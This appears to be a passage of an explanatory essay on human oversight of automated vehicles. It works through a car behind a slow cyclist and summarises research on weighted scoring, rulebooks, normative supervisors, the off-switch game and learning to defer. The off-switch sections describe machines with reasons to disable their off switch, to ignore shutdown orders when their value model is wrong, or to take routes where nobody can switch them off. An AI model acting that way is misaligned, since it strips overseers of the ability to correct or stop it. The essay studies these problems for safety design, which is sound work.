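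The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. The cyclists in the Delft field test were 25 years old on average, and all were experienced. A threshold calibrated on them comes with no guarantee for a child or a 75-year-old, who may become uneasy much sooner. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the home where it will work. A car maker could likewise collect new examples in each country.

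The monitor itself can cause the change. Once it makes the car overtake at the first sign of discomfort, long periods of following become rare and close passes become common, so the encounters no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The designers would have to collect a new sample with the monitor switched on and check whether the old threshold still catches 95% of the problems.

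## Choosing an action when the reasons conflict

The Delft supervisor determines when the car should reconsider its plan, but not what it should do instead. When the car is behind the cyclist, every option goes against somebody's reasons. Designers must therefore decide in advance how the software will choose. They can add up everyone's scores, rank the rules by importance, or write rules with exceptions and use a logic program to determine which ones apply.

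### Adding up the scores

Suryana and colleagues took the first approach in the companion paper to the supervisor. They give each candidate path *T* a total score:

*S*(*T*) = *B*(*w*) · Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σ_b *α*ᵢ_b *F*ᵢ_b(*T*)

*F*ᵢ_b is the score for reason *b* of stakeholder *i*, averaged over the time steps of the path. The *α*'s divide each stakeholder's concern among their reasons, and the *w*'s divide influence among the stakeholders. *B* is a balance factor that penalises uneven weights. In the cyclist case each stakeholder has one reason, so the *α*'s drop out. With equal weights *B* is 1, and the total is the mean of the three stakeholders' average scores.

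They compared four paths on a road without oncoming traffic:

| Path | What the car does | Whom it favours, according to Suryana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small-gap overtake | Passes with minimal clearance | Driver |
| Medium-gap overtake | Passes with more room | Driver and cyclist, with some concern for the policymaker |
| Large-gap overtake | Passes with a wide gap, far into the opposite lane | Cyclist and driver |
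| Conservative following | Stays behind | Policymaker |

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. This is odd, since the cyclist has a third of the influence and that overtake leaves the cyclist the least room.

Averaging over time partly explains this. If the cyclist's score is 0.3 for the two seconds in which the car passes and 1 for the rest of an 18-second trip, the average is still 0.92. With a weight of one third, the close pass lowers the path's total score by less than 0.03. Another 17 seconds of uneventful driving would raise the average to 0.96, although the pass would be just as unpleasant.

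The shape of the scores matters too. Take a car that passes 1.5 metres from the cyclist and half a metre over the line. With the supervisor's settings, moving the car one metre further left raises the cyclist's safety score from 0.27 to 0.33 at the closest moment, and lowers the policymaker's from 0.90 to 0.74. The cyclist would need about 2.7 times the policymaker's weight before the extra metre paid off at that moment. An exponential curve flattens as it falls, so a stakeholder who is already badly off has little left to lose in the sum. (These figures follow from the published formulas. The paper doesn't break down its result.)

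If designers instead judged each path by the lowest score that anyone gets at any moment, the top-ranked path would change to a wide overtake. Close following for 20 seconds would score 0.14, a small-gap overtake 0.27, and a wider overtake more than that. Designers can easily make this moral choice between an average and a minimum by accident.

### Small changes in the weights

Suryana and colleagues also varied the weights and recorded which path ranked first. Strong weight on the driver favoured the small gap, weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and weight on the policymaker favoured following. Minor shifts in the weights abruptly changed the top-ranked path.

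Suppose, as an invented example, that the small-gap path averages 0.97 for the policymaker and 0.85 for the cyclist, the large-gap path averages 0.90 and 0.91, and the driver does equally well on both. With equal weights, the small gap wins by 0.003. Moving three percentage points of weight from the policymaker to the cyclist makes the large gap win. Few people could justify a weight of 0.33 for the cyclist over one of 0.36, but the car passes the cyclist at a very different distance depending on which is used, even though the totals barely differ.

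The balance factor doesn't help with this. Suryana and colleagues added it because meaningful human control fails if the software ignores a relevant stakeholder altogether. For *n* stakeholders and ideal weights *w*\*, which are normally equal, it is

*B* = (1 − √(Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²/*n*) / √(Σ*w*ᵢ\*²)) · min(*w*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ\*)

The balance function, *B*, depends only on the weights, so once designers have fixed those, it multiplies every path's total by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, every total is low, but the same path wins as without *B*. If the weight is exactly zero, every path scores zero and none wins. Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want stricter compliance with the law may sometimes have to change *B* as well as the weights, but for any given set of positive weights, changing *B* can't alter the choice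 of path. *B* could still serve as a warning to whoever sets the weights.

Anyone who uses it that way should check the arithmetic first. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the printed formula gives about 0.40, but the paper reports 0.487. Leaving out the denominator √(Σ*w*ᵢ\*²) gives the reported value, so the code may differ from the formula.

A weighted sum also carries over every fault in the scores and can only choose among the paths the planner supplies. If the planner added a fifth path that drops back to 13 metres and stays there, the loophole in the supervisor's formulas would give it nearly full marks from everyone, and it would score higher than the three overtakes under almost any weights.

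### Putting the rules in order

In a weighted sum, enough convenience for the driver can outweigh almost any amount of crowding. Engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy wanted some considerations to be exempt from such trade-offs. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes their method.

A rule assigns each possible outcome a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* breaks less badly. When the rules form a single ordered list, the method compares outcomes on the top rule and moves down only to break ties. It doesn't exclude any outcome, because sometimes every option is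 bad and the car still has to take the least bad one.

In one example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane, the car can't stop in time, and the only way around is to cross a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks above obeying the line marking, so the car crosses.

The cyclist case is harder because nobody is about to crash. Suppose that avoiding collisions ranks first and none of the four paths risks one. Three rules remain, with invented violations:

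| Rule | Follow | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on your side of the line (metres over) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Pass at 1.5 metres or more (metres short) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow closely for at most 10 seconds (seconds over) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These three rules can be ranked in six ways. In the three rankings that put the line above the time limit, the car follows. In two others, it overtakes with a medium gap. It overtakes with the small gap, which the weighted sum chose, only if the time limit comes first, the line second and the clearance last. It never chooses the large gap, because the medium gap does at least as well on every rule. Designers who use this method have to decide whether waiting or crossing the line matters more, but not how many seconds of waiting are worth a metre over the line.

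Censi and colleagues saw a similar effect when their planner had to pass a stationary vehicle. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close when they ranked lane keeping above clearance, but it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room when they reversed the order.

In another test, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake before hitting the vehicle there. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above other collisions, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit a vehicle driving against the traffic. The second ranking led to a faster impact but avoided a collision that would be the car's fault. Some people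 will think that right and others will find it appalling, but they can see in the rulebook which priority they disagree about.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict ranking has a serious weakness. Breaking a higher-ranked rule, even slightly, always counts as worse than breaking a lower-ranked one, however badly. If the line ranks above the time limit, the car will follow the cyclist for an hour rather than put a wheel ten centimetres over the line. If the time limit ranks higher, exceeding it by one second is enough to justify any collision-free crossing.

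*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions can either obey its owner or stay in the garage. Staying in the garage is the only way to eliminate the risk of a collision, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves.

They propose a looser ranking in which each norm counts *b* times as much as the norm one rank below it. With *b* = 10, a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. As *b* grows, the result approaches a strict ranking. In their tests on a version of Pac-Man, increasing *b* improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower norm much worse.

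This is again a weighted sum, with weights that follow the ranks. Censi and colleagues also allow weights, but only between rules of equal rank. Their arrangement seems better for a car, as long as the top ranks contain few rules and those rules ignore risks too small to matter. Otherwise the rules would keep the car from driving at all.

### Rules with exceptions

Traffic law has many exceptions, which are awkward to express in an ordered list. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. To apply this law, software needs definitions such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe".

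Defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations that give way to exceptions, can represent this conflict. The prohibition leads to "do not proceed" unless something blocks that conclusion. The permission blocks it when the conditions for turning are met, but doesn't require the car to turn.

For the cyclist, designers could write a ban on crossing the line, with an exception for passing cyclists riding at less than 10 mph, which one of the Delft interviewees attributed to British law. They could add that passing within 1.5 metres counts as unsafe. The exception would cover a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, so the software would reject only the small-gap overtake and leave the base controller to choose among the other three paths by its own criteria. If those criteria favour a smooth ride, the car may well keep following the cyclist.

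An earlier filter of this kind appears in Ronald Arkin's 2008 paper *Governing Lethal Behavior*, which proposed embedding ethics in the control architecture of armed robots. His "ethical governor" was meant to check a proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and to block the attack if it violated them.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a filter for software that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Before each move, a theorem prover works out which actions comply with the norms, and the trained agent picks the one it rates highest. If none complies, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it obeys minus the number it breaks, and allows the highest-scoring one.

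They tested it on Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special "power pellet", the player can also eat ghosts for 200 points each. The supervisor had to stop an agent trained to do this. Each row covers 100 games:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
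| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid dangerous places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor saves a report with the state of the game whenever the agent breaks a norm. From these reports, Neufeld and colleagues learned that the agent sometimes had no compliant move left, for instance when ghosts had cornered it. It could also eat a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move, and because the ghost only became edible during that move, the norm didn't apply in time. They identified four places in the maze where these violations could happen and added a norm to keep the agent away from them. The number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one in 100 games to none, which is little evidence by itself, but the reports give a reason to expect that the new norm should help.

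The score for choosing the lesser evil is cruder, because it counts every norm equally. Suppose a car must either hit a cyclist, which breaks one norm, or cross a line without indicating, which breaks two. By this count, the car should hit the cyclist. To avoid this result, its designers would have to include severity or priority in the count.

Designers can also use the norms during training by penalizing the agent for each violation instead of filtering its actions, but this removes the check on each move. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained agents under two conflicting norms, a stronger one to eat a ghost before the score reached 100 and a weaker one to eat no ghosts. With the same penalties, agents trained with one learning algorithm broke the stronger norm in about 4% of games, while agents trained with another broke it in about 41%.

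### Learning priorities from corrections

A normative supervisor applies norms written in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a shield whose rules and priorities people build up by correcting it. The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge and can push people off it into the water. Under one rule, the robot should wait if someone is on the bridge. Under another, it should rescue anyone who is drowning.

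Two rules conflict when both apply and no single next action satisfies both. A priority between them then determines which obligation holds, and the shield blocks every action that doesn't satisfy it. When the robot gets a case wrong, a "moral judge", who can be a person or a program, tells it what it should have done and why. The software then adds the missing rule or priority to its list.

If the list doesn't rank two conflicting rules, the software picks one at random. A car that had learned "obey the line" and "don't crowd the cyclist", but no order between them, would need to stick with the rule it picked, since picking again at every time step could send it out of its lane and back.

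In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the robot in simulation and taught it to put rescue above waiting. It delivered its package in all 1,000 runs. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of them. The two rules conflicted in 44 runs, and in each of these the robot pushed someone off the bridge on its way.

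A comparison robot, which had learned from a weighted sum of rewards, also delivered every package. It carried out rescues in all 874 runs in which someone fell, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. (It also went to the spot where someone was about to fall and waited there. The other robot had often finished its delivery before the fall, so the lower number of rescues doesn't mean that it left people to drown.)

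The strict priority kept an option that served both reasons from being considered. The same could happen behind the cyclist if comfort outranked the law and the car crossed the line even though the line ended 200 metres ahead.

The comparison robot's advantage depended on knowing how long people take to drown. Dargasz argues that a judge who doesn't know this has good reason to put rescue first, and that this priority carries over to new conditions. To test this, she started every run with the rescue-first robot facing the conflict and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone into the water in 456. With a 30% chance, it arrived in time in only 413 runs and pushed someone into the water in 450. The robot followed its priority perfectly in both tests, but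 in the second it pushed someone into the water more often than it arrived in time. Dargasz acknowledges that such results may lead people to object to the priority.

Two other findings matter when adding such a layer to an existing controller. In one test, a person permanently blocked the shorter of two bridges, which the robot had learned to use while training without the shield. With the shield switched on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. After training with the shield on, it used the other bridge and delivered every time. The second finding concerns the duty not to push people. Under the judge's interpretation, the robot had to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the robot had learned only to avoid collisions. An inspector could not have detected this mismatch by reading the robot's list of reasons.

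The robot's task is to deliver the package, and moral reasons always override the task. If designers built a car the same way, with getting the driver to work as its task, no amount of lateness could justify crossing the line unless they entered lateness as a separate reason.

### Who may set the weights

Each method requires somebody to make moral decisions before the car drives, and leaves different evidence for an auditor:

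| Method | What people decide beforehand | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores, weights and how to combine them | Each path's total, and which weights would have changed the choice |
| Rulebook | How to measure each violation, and the order of the rules | The highest rule on which the chosen and rejected paths differ |
| Normative supervisor | Norms, definitions and exceptions | Which norms applied, and the report on each violation |
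| Reason-based shield | Which facts the software recognises, and who acts as judge | The rules and priorities the software has learned |

Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their scores when approving a vehicle, without access to the manufacturer's source code. An inspector could also try to infer the weights from a chosen path, but a wide range of weights leads to the same path, so one decision reveals little about them. A rulebook is easier to check, because an inspector can see directly whether the line ranks above the cyclist's comfort.

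A decision can be open to inspection and still have been made by the wrong people. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised earlier planners with built-in ethical principles. In Suryana and colleagues' summary of the objection, it was unclear how the designers had selected the principles, how conflicts were resolved, and how the resulting decisions fitted the law and public expectations.

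Suryana and colleagues offer meaningful human control as a reply. Their method identifies the stakeholders, scores their reasons and shows the trade-offs between those reasons. This answers the complaint about hidden conflicts fairly well, but does less to answer the complaint about selection. They say the method doesn't prescribe ethically appropriate weights, and they leave finding a principled way to set the weights to future work.

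Equal weights are not a neutral starting point, because they depend on how the designers count stakeholders. If the designers add the drivers stuck behind the car as a fourth stakeholder, people who want to get moving hold half the weight instead of a third. Equal weights also average the road authority's ban on overtaking with the driver's impatience, although the authority has legal power to forbid overtaking and hasn't agreed to this averaging.

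Censi and colleagues are clearer about who should decide. They hold that national and global regulation should set the rules and priorities on safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. Manufacturers could choose the rest. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules at the time, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They expected these to fall into about a dozen priority groups. A public body could plausibly work through the 66 pairs that a dozen groups form, rather than the 19,900 pairs that 200 rules form.

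In the cyclist case, the choice depends on whether staying within the line or keeping to the time limit takes priority. A road authority could settle this by stating when a car may cross the line to pass a slow cyclist, as the exception for cyclists below 10 mph does. If it doesn't, the manufacturer makes the choice. A driver who could adjust the weights would be making it partly to the cyclist's disadvantage.

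## Deciding when a person should decide

If designers have not settled in advance whether avoiding a delay behind the cyclist matters more than not crossing the line, the car can hand the decision to a person. This helps only if the person would decide better than the car and the answer is worth the wait.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, since a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable it. The robot in the paper aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good a particular action is. It can carry out the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either approve it or switch the robot off. The same calculation applies to any machine that can hand over a decision. For the car, the action is crossing the line, and switching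 off means staying behind the cyclist.

Suppose crossing is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Crossing without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and staying is worth 0. If the car asks a person who errs at rate *e*, it makes a good crossing with probability 0.6(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability 0.4*e*. Asking is therefore worth 6 − 14*e* on average, which is better than staying if the person errs less than about 43% of the time.

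If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, crossing without asking is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11*e*, so asking is better only when *e* is below about 0.18. Asking a person who is wrong a quarter of the time now makes the expected outcome worse, though it was well worth doing in the first case.

The table extends the calculation to other probabilities, with the same values of +10 and −20:

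| Probability that crossing is good | Best result without asking | Result of asking someone who never errs | Error rate below which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

As a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor has to become more reliable too, because a supervisor whose interventions improved the first version of a car may make a later version perform worse.

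These probabilities are the machine's own estimates, which may be wrong. An overconfident machine can therefore act without asking a reliable supervisor when it should ask. Suppose the car's software puts the chance of a good crossing at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the available person errs only 5% of the time. The software calculates a value of 9.7 for crossing and about 9.4 for asking, so the car crosses. At the true probability, crossing is worth −2 and asking is worth 5.3.

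### What the theorem assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person approves the action exactly when it is good for her, asking is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The person's answer is valuable because it carries information about the action. A random shutdown by lightning would carry no such information, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself.

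The advantage of asking first can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a digital assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that she will like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

The theorem assumes that the machine aims at the person's benefit and interprets her answer correctly. It also assumes that she knows what the action is worth, that asking her has no downside, and that the model ends after one decision. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed.

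The machine must also choose whatever has the highest expected value. Neth points out that designers may prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such a machine sometimes avoids information because it could be misleading, so a design meant to be cautious may ask a person less often.

### When the person is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes. In their example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, they found that the machine should ask only if its uncertainty is great enough to outweigh the person's mistakes.

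Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of mistakes, including different error rates for good and bad actions. In the second worked case, let *r* be the share of good crossings that the person refuses and *w* the share of bad ones that she approves. Asking is then worth 9 − 9*r* − 2*w*. Someone who approves everything adds nothing, because the result is 7, the same as without a supervisor. Someone who refuses everything brings it down to 0. (The main theorem in the paper has a misprint that would make asking an infallible person worth −2 in the first case. The proof has the correct formula.)

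Misunderstandings count as errors too. Neth considers a machine that sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes". If the person is wrong 10% of the time and the speech recognition independently swaps 10% of the answers, the car receives the wrong answer 18% of the time. In the second case, this removes almost all the advantage of asking.

Designers could make the machine less sure of itself so that it asks more often. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

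Another remedy is to ask people only about small steps that they can judge easily. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), an essay on the theory behind the off-switch game, suggests this. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) A commenter on the essay objected that a person can approve small steps without seeing their consequences, for instance when approving the individual bits that a machine sends over the internet. Similarly, an operator who approves "steer five degrees left" has not judged whether the overtaking manoeuvre is safe.

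### When asking takes time

In the second case, asking someone with a 5% error rate is worth 8.45, so if the delay reduces that value by more than 1.45, it is better to cross without asking. A few more seconds behind the cyclist matter little. But a car travelling at 54 km/h covers 30 metres in the two seconds it waits for an answer, and it needs only 26.25 metres to stop, so emergency braking can't depend on asking.

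Waiting can also be worse when other machines are involved, because one of them may act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether machines that would defer to a person when acting alone still do so when they interact.

Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up each mug. Such a robot would be safe but useless in practice, so a robot that weighs the burden of asking will sometimes act without permission. They also show that the theorem fails when the game continues for many rounds. If the person answers a proposal by switching the robot off, the robot learns that this action is bad. But with 99 rounds left, it may do better to stay on and propose something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this by letting the person reject an action without ending the game.

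Freedman and Gleave argue that such failures may be mild, since the machines in their examples usually pause or act cautiously and are unlikely to carry out the action the person rejected. That is reassuring if the car is still behind the cyclist, but pausing could be the most dangerous option if it is already in the opposite lane.

### When the machine has the wrong model of people

A machine can be uncertain about what people want and still rule out the truth. In Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a programming mistake causes a sign error in 10% of runs. In half of these, an action that really loses 50 points appears to gain 54. The machine then ignores the order to shut down, because nothing it could learn from the order would make the action look bad. Averaged over all games, these runs lose 2.5 points per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average score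 is negative whatever the person does.

Carey's partial remedy is to program the machine to obey a shutdown order without evaluating it. The person can then average 0.9 points. But if the faulty machine can take a route on which nobody can switch it off, it does so, and the problem returns. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this either, because a large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

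Carey argues that safety should depend on something like one small verified module rather than on a complete and correct model of human values. This also supports keeping the supervisory layer separate from the base controller. If the monitor decides when to call a person, and the person's order goes straight to the brakes, a mistake in the base controller's estimate of what people want cannot cancel the order.

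However, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can do better than one that always obeys. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. As the robot learns a person's preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for that person.

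This advantage depends on the robot's model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys too often if its model leaves out something that matters to people, and obeys more often if its model includes irrelevant considerations. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

Suppose the car's model includes only arrival time and traffic law, and the passenger tells it to drop further back from the cyclist. No weighting of arrival time and traffic law would justify that order (unless she wants to arrive late), so the car would ignore it. Milli and colleagues propose treating a robot's refusal of a person's first order as a sign that its model is missing something. With this check, the car would obey the passenger, and its designers would learn that they had left out the cyclist's comfort.

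### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a digital assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

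| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. The pair earns 1.75 points if the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the older code does little harm on the wrong computer. Not asking can therefore be the best policy even when the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

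If either the person or the machine knows everything the other does, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can, counterintuitively, mean that the machine should ask less often.

The cyclist case lies between the extremes. The passenger knows whether the meeting matters, while the car's sensors may give it a better view of the opposite lane. If the car just asks her "shall I overtake?", she has to guess about the traffic. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can decide alone. The car could therefore show the passenger what its sensors detect and let her decide, or ask her how urgent the trip is and decide itself.

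### Learning to defer

Designers need error rates that none of these models provides. A method called learning to defer estimates them from data. Engineers collect cases with both the correct answer and a person's answer, then train the software to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand over to a person. The ideal rule hands over a case when the person's expected error, plus any penalty for asking, is lower than the software's expected error.

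Suppose a self-driving car is wrong in 10% of its decisions at night, while a remote operator looking at a dark image is wrong in 15%. Suppose also that when a cyclist waves the car past, the car is wrong 40% of the time and the operator only 5%. A rule based on the car's confidence alone might hand over both the night decisions and the cyclist decisions, but a rule that includes the operator's errors would hand over only the cyclist decisions. KnowNo, the system for robots that ask for help, doesn't account for the person's errors.

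Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested a method of this kind on images from 100 categories. Their classifier alone was right 79.28% of the time. They simulated experts who were right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed on the rest. The set-up implies that an expert who knows 50 categories would be right only about 47% of the time overall, but that the expert and classifier together would be right about 87% of the time if the software always handed over the right images. In the tests, for experts who knew 30 to 90 categories, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one based on confidence scores.

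The training method affects whether a system learns to defer to an expert. With an earlier method, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's error on the training data fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring appeared to offer no benefit.

More recent work covers situations closer to a real control room. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose availability changes. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study software that learns both which expert to choose and what information to give that expert. They show that simply combining separate training objectives for these two choices can lead to the wrong rule.

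Applying this to the cyclist would be difficult because each case in the data needs a right answer. Researchers can check whether a picture shows a bird, but people may disagree about whether the car should have crossed the line. The error rates could also change once the rule is in use. An operator who judged every case during data collection may pay less attention when calls from the car are rare.

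### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which both sides learn. At each step, an AI system chooses whether to act or ask, and a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the proposed action only if the system asks and she chooses to oversee. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so safety depends on giving the system a reason to ask.

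They prove that if the system benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch does not make the person worse off. The proof has two conditions:

- The interaction is a potential game. There is one shared quantity, and whenever either side alone changes its behaviour, this quantity changes by exactly as much as that side's own payoff.
- Being asked less often does not reduce the rest of the person's payoff, the part outside the shared quantity. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

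If the system gains from acting without asking, the shared quantity must have risen. Under the second condition, the rest of the person's payoff has not fallen, so her total payoff can't have fallen either. The second condition may fail for a passenger who values being consulted for its own sake.

Designers can meet both conditions by giving the two sides the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The result is then almost true by definition, because anything that benefits one side benefits the other equally. For this case, Overman and Bayati also prove that if the two sides can avoid unsafe actions at all, there is a way to do so with the least possible oversight, which neither side can safely reduce by changing its own behaviour alone.

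In one test, researchers placed lava across a route that a simulated agent had already learned. The overseer knew only which moves avoided the lava and picked one of them at random. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava, and each side intervened in about 28% of steps.

The other test used office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The system asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. But a language model played the person, and the researchers built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it gives little evidence about human supervisors, who can make mistakes such as approving the wrong guest list. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

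The guarantee also weakens quickly if the two sides' rewards differ. If each side's reward can differ from a shared one by up to *κ* per step, the person may lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the loss could reach 40 points. In the first test, the penalty for stepping into lava was 50. The theorem also covers only the interests that the reward includes. If designers leave out the cyclist's discomfort, the car can learn to stop asking about it without violating the theorem.

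### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. The table gives the average differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the combination did worse.

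| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows fit the lesson of the off-switch game. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a person who was less accurate than the AI could overrule correct answers. In one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest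 that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and laboratory tasks may not resemble supervision of a moving car. The AI systems tested date from 2023 or earlier. As AI improves, more decisions will probably fall into the last row, where giving a person the final say lowers accuracy. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and then it matters more whether a person with AI does better than a person alone.

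They suggest giving each side only the parts of a task that it does better. In the cyclist example, the car could check that the opposite lane is clear, the passenger could say whether she is in a hurry, and a traffic centre could decide whether the car may cross the line. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. On average, their combinations did better than either side alone (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be negative.

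## Keeping a constant human supervisor able to intervene

A level 2 driver has to step in unprompted, because the car may give no warning before it makes a mistake. This works only under five conditions:

- The driver notices that something is wrong.
- The driver understands that the car will not deal with it.
- Enough time remains to act.
- The driver has authority, meaning that the car gives way when the driver steers or brakes.
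- At least one safe action is still available.

While the car follows the cyclist, the driver has plenty of time, and the first condition is the most likely to fail because the driver may not notice the cyclist's unease. Once the car pulls out, the driver has less time. In the earlier overtaking example, the car starts 12 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h and accelerates at 2 m/s². Suppose the driver sees an oncoming lorry and brakes at 6 m/s². The car stays behind the cyclist, and can return to its lane at once, only if the driver starts braking within three seconds of the car starting to accelerate. If the driver brakes later, the car ends up beside the cyclist, who blocks its way back into the lane.

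### The time budget

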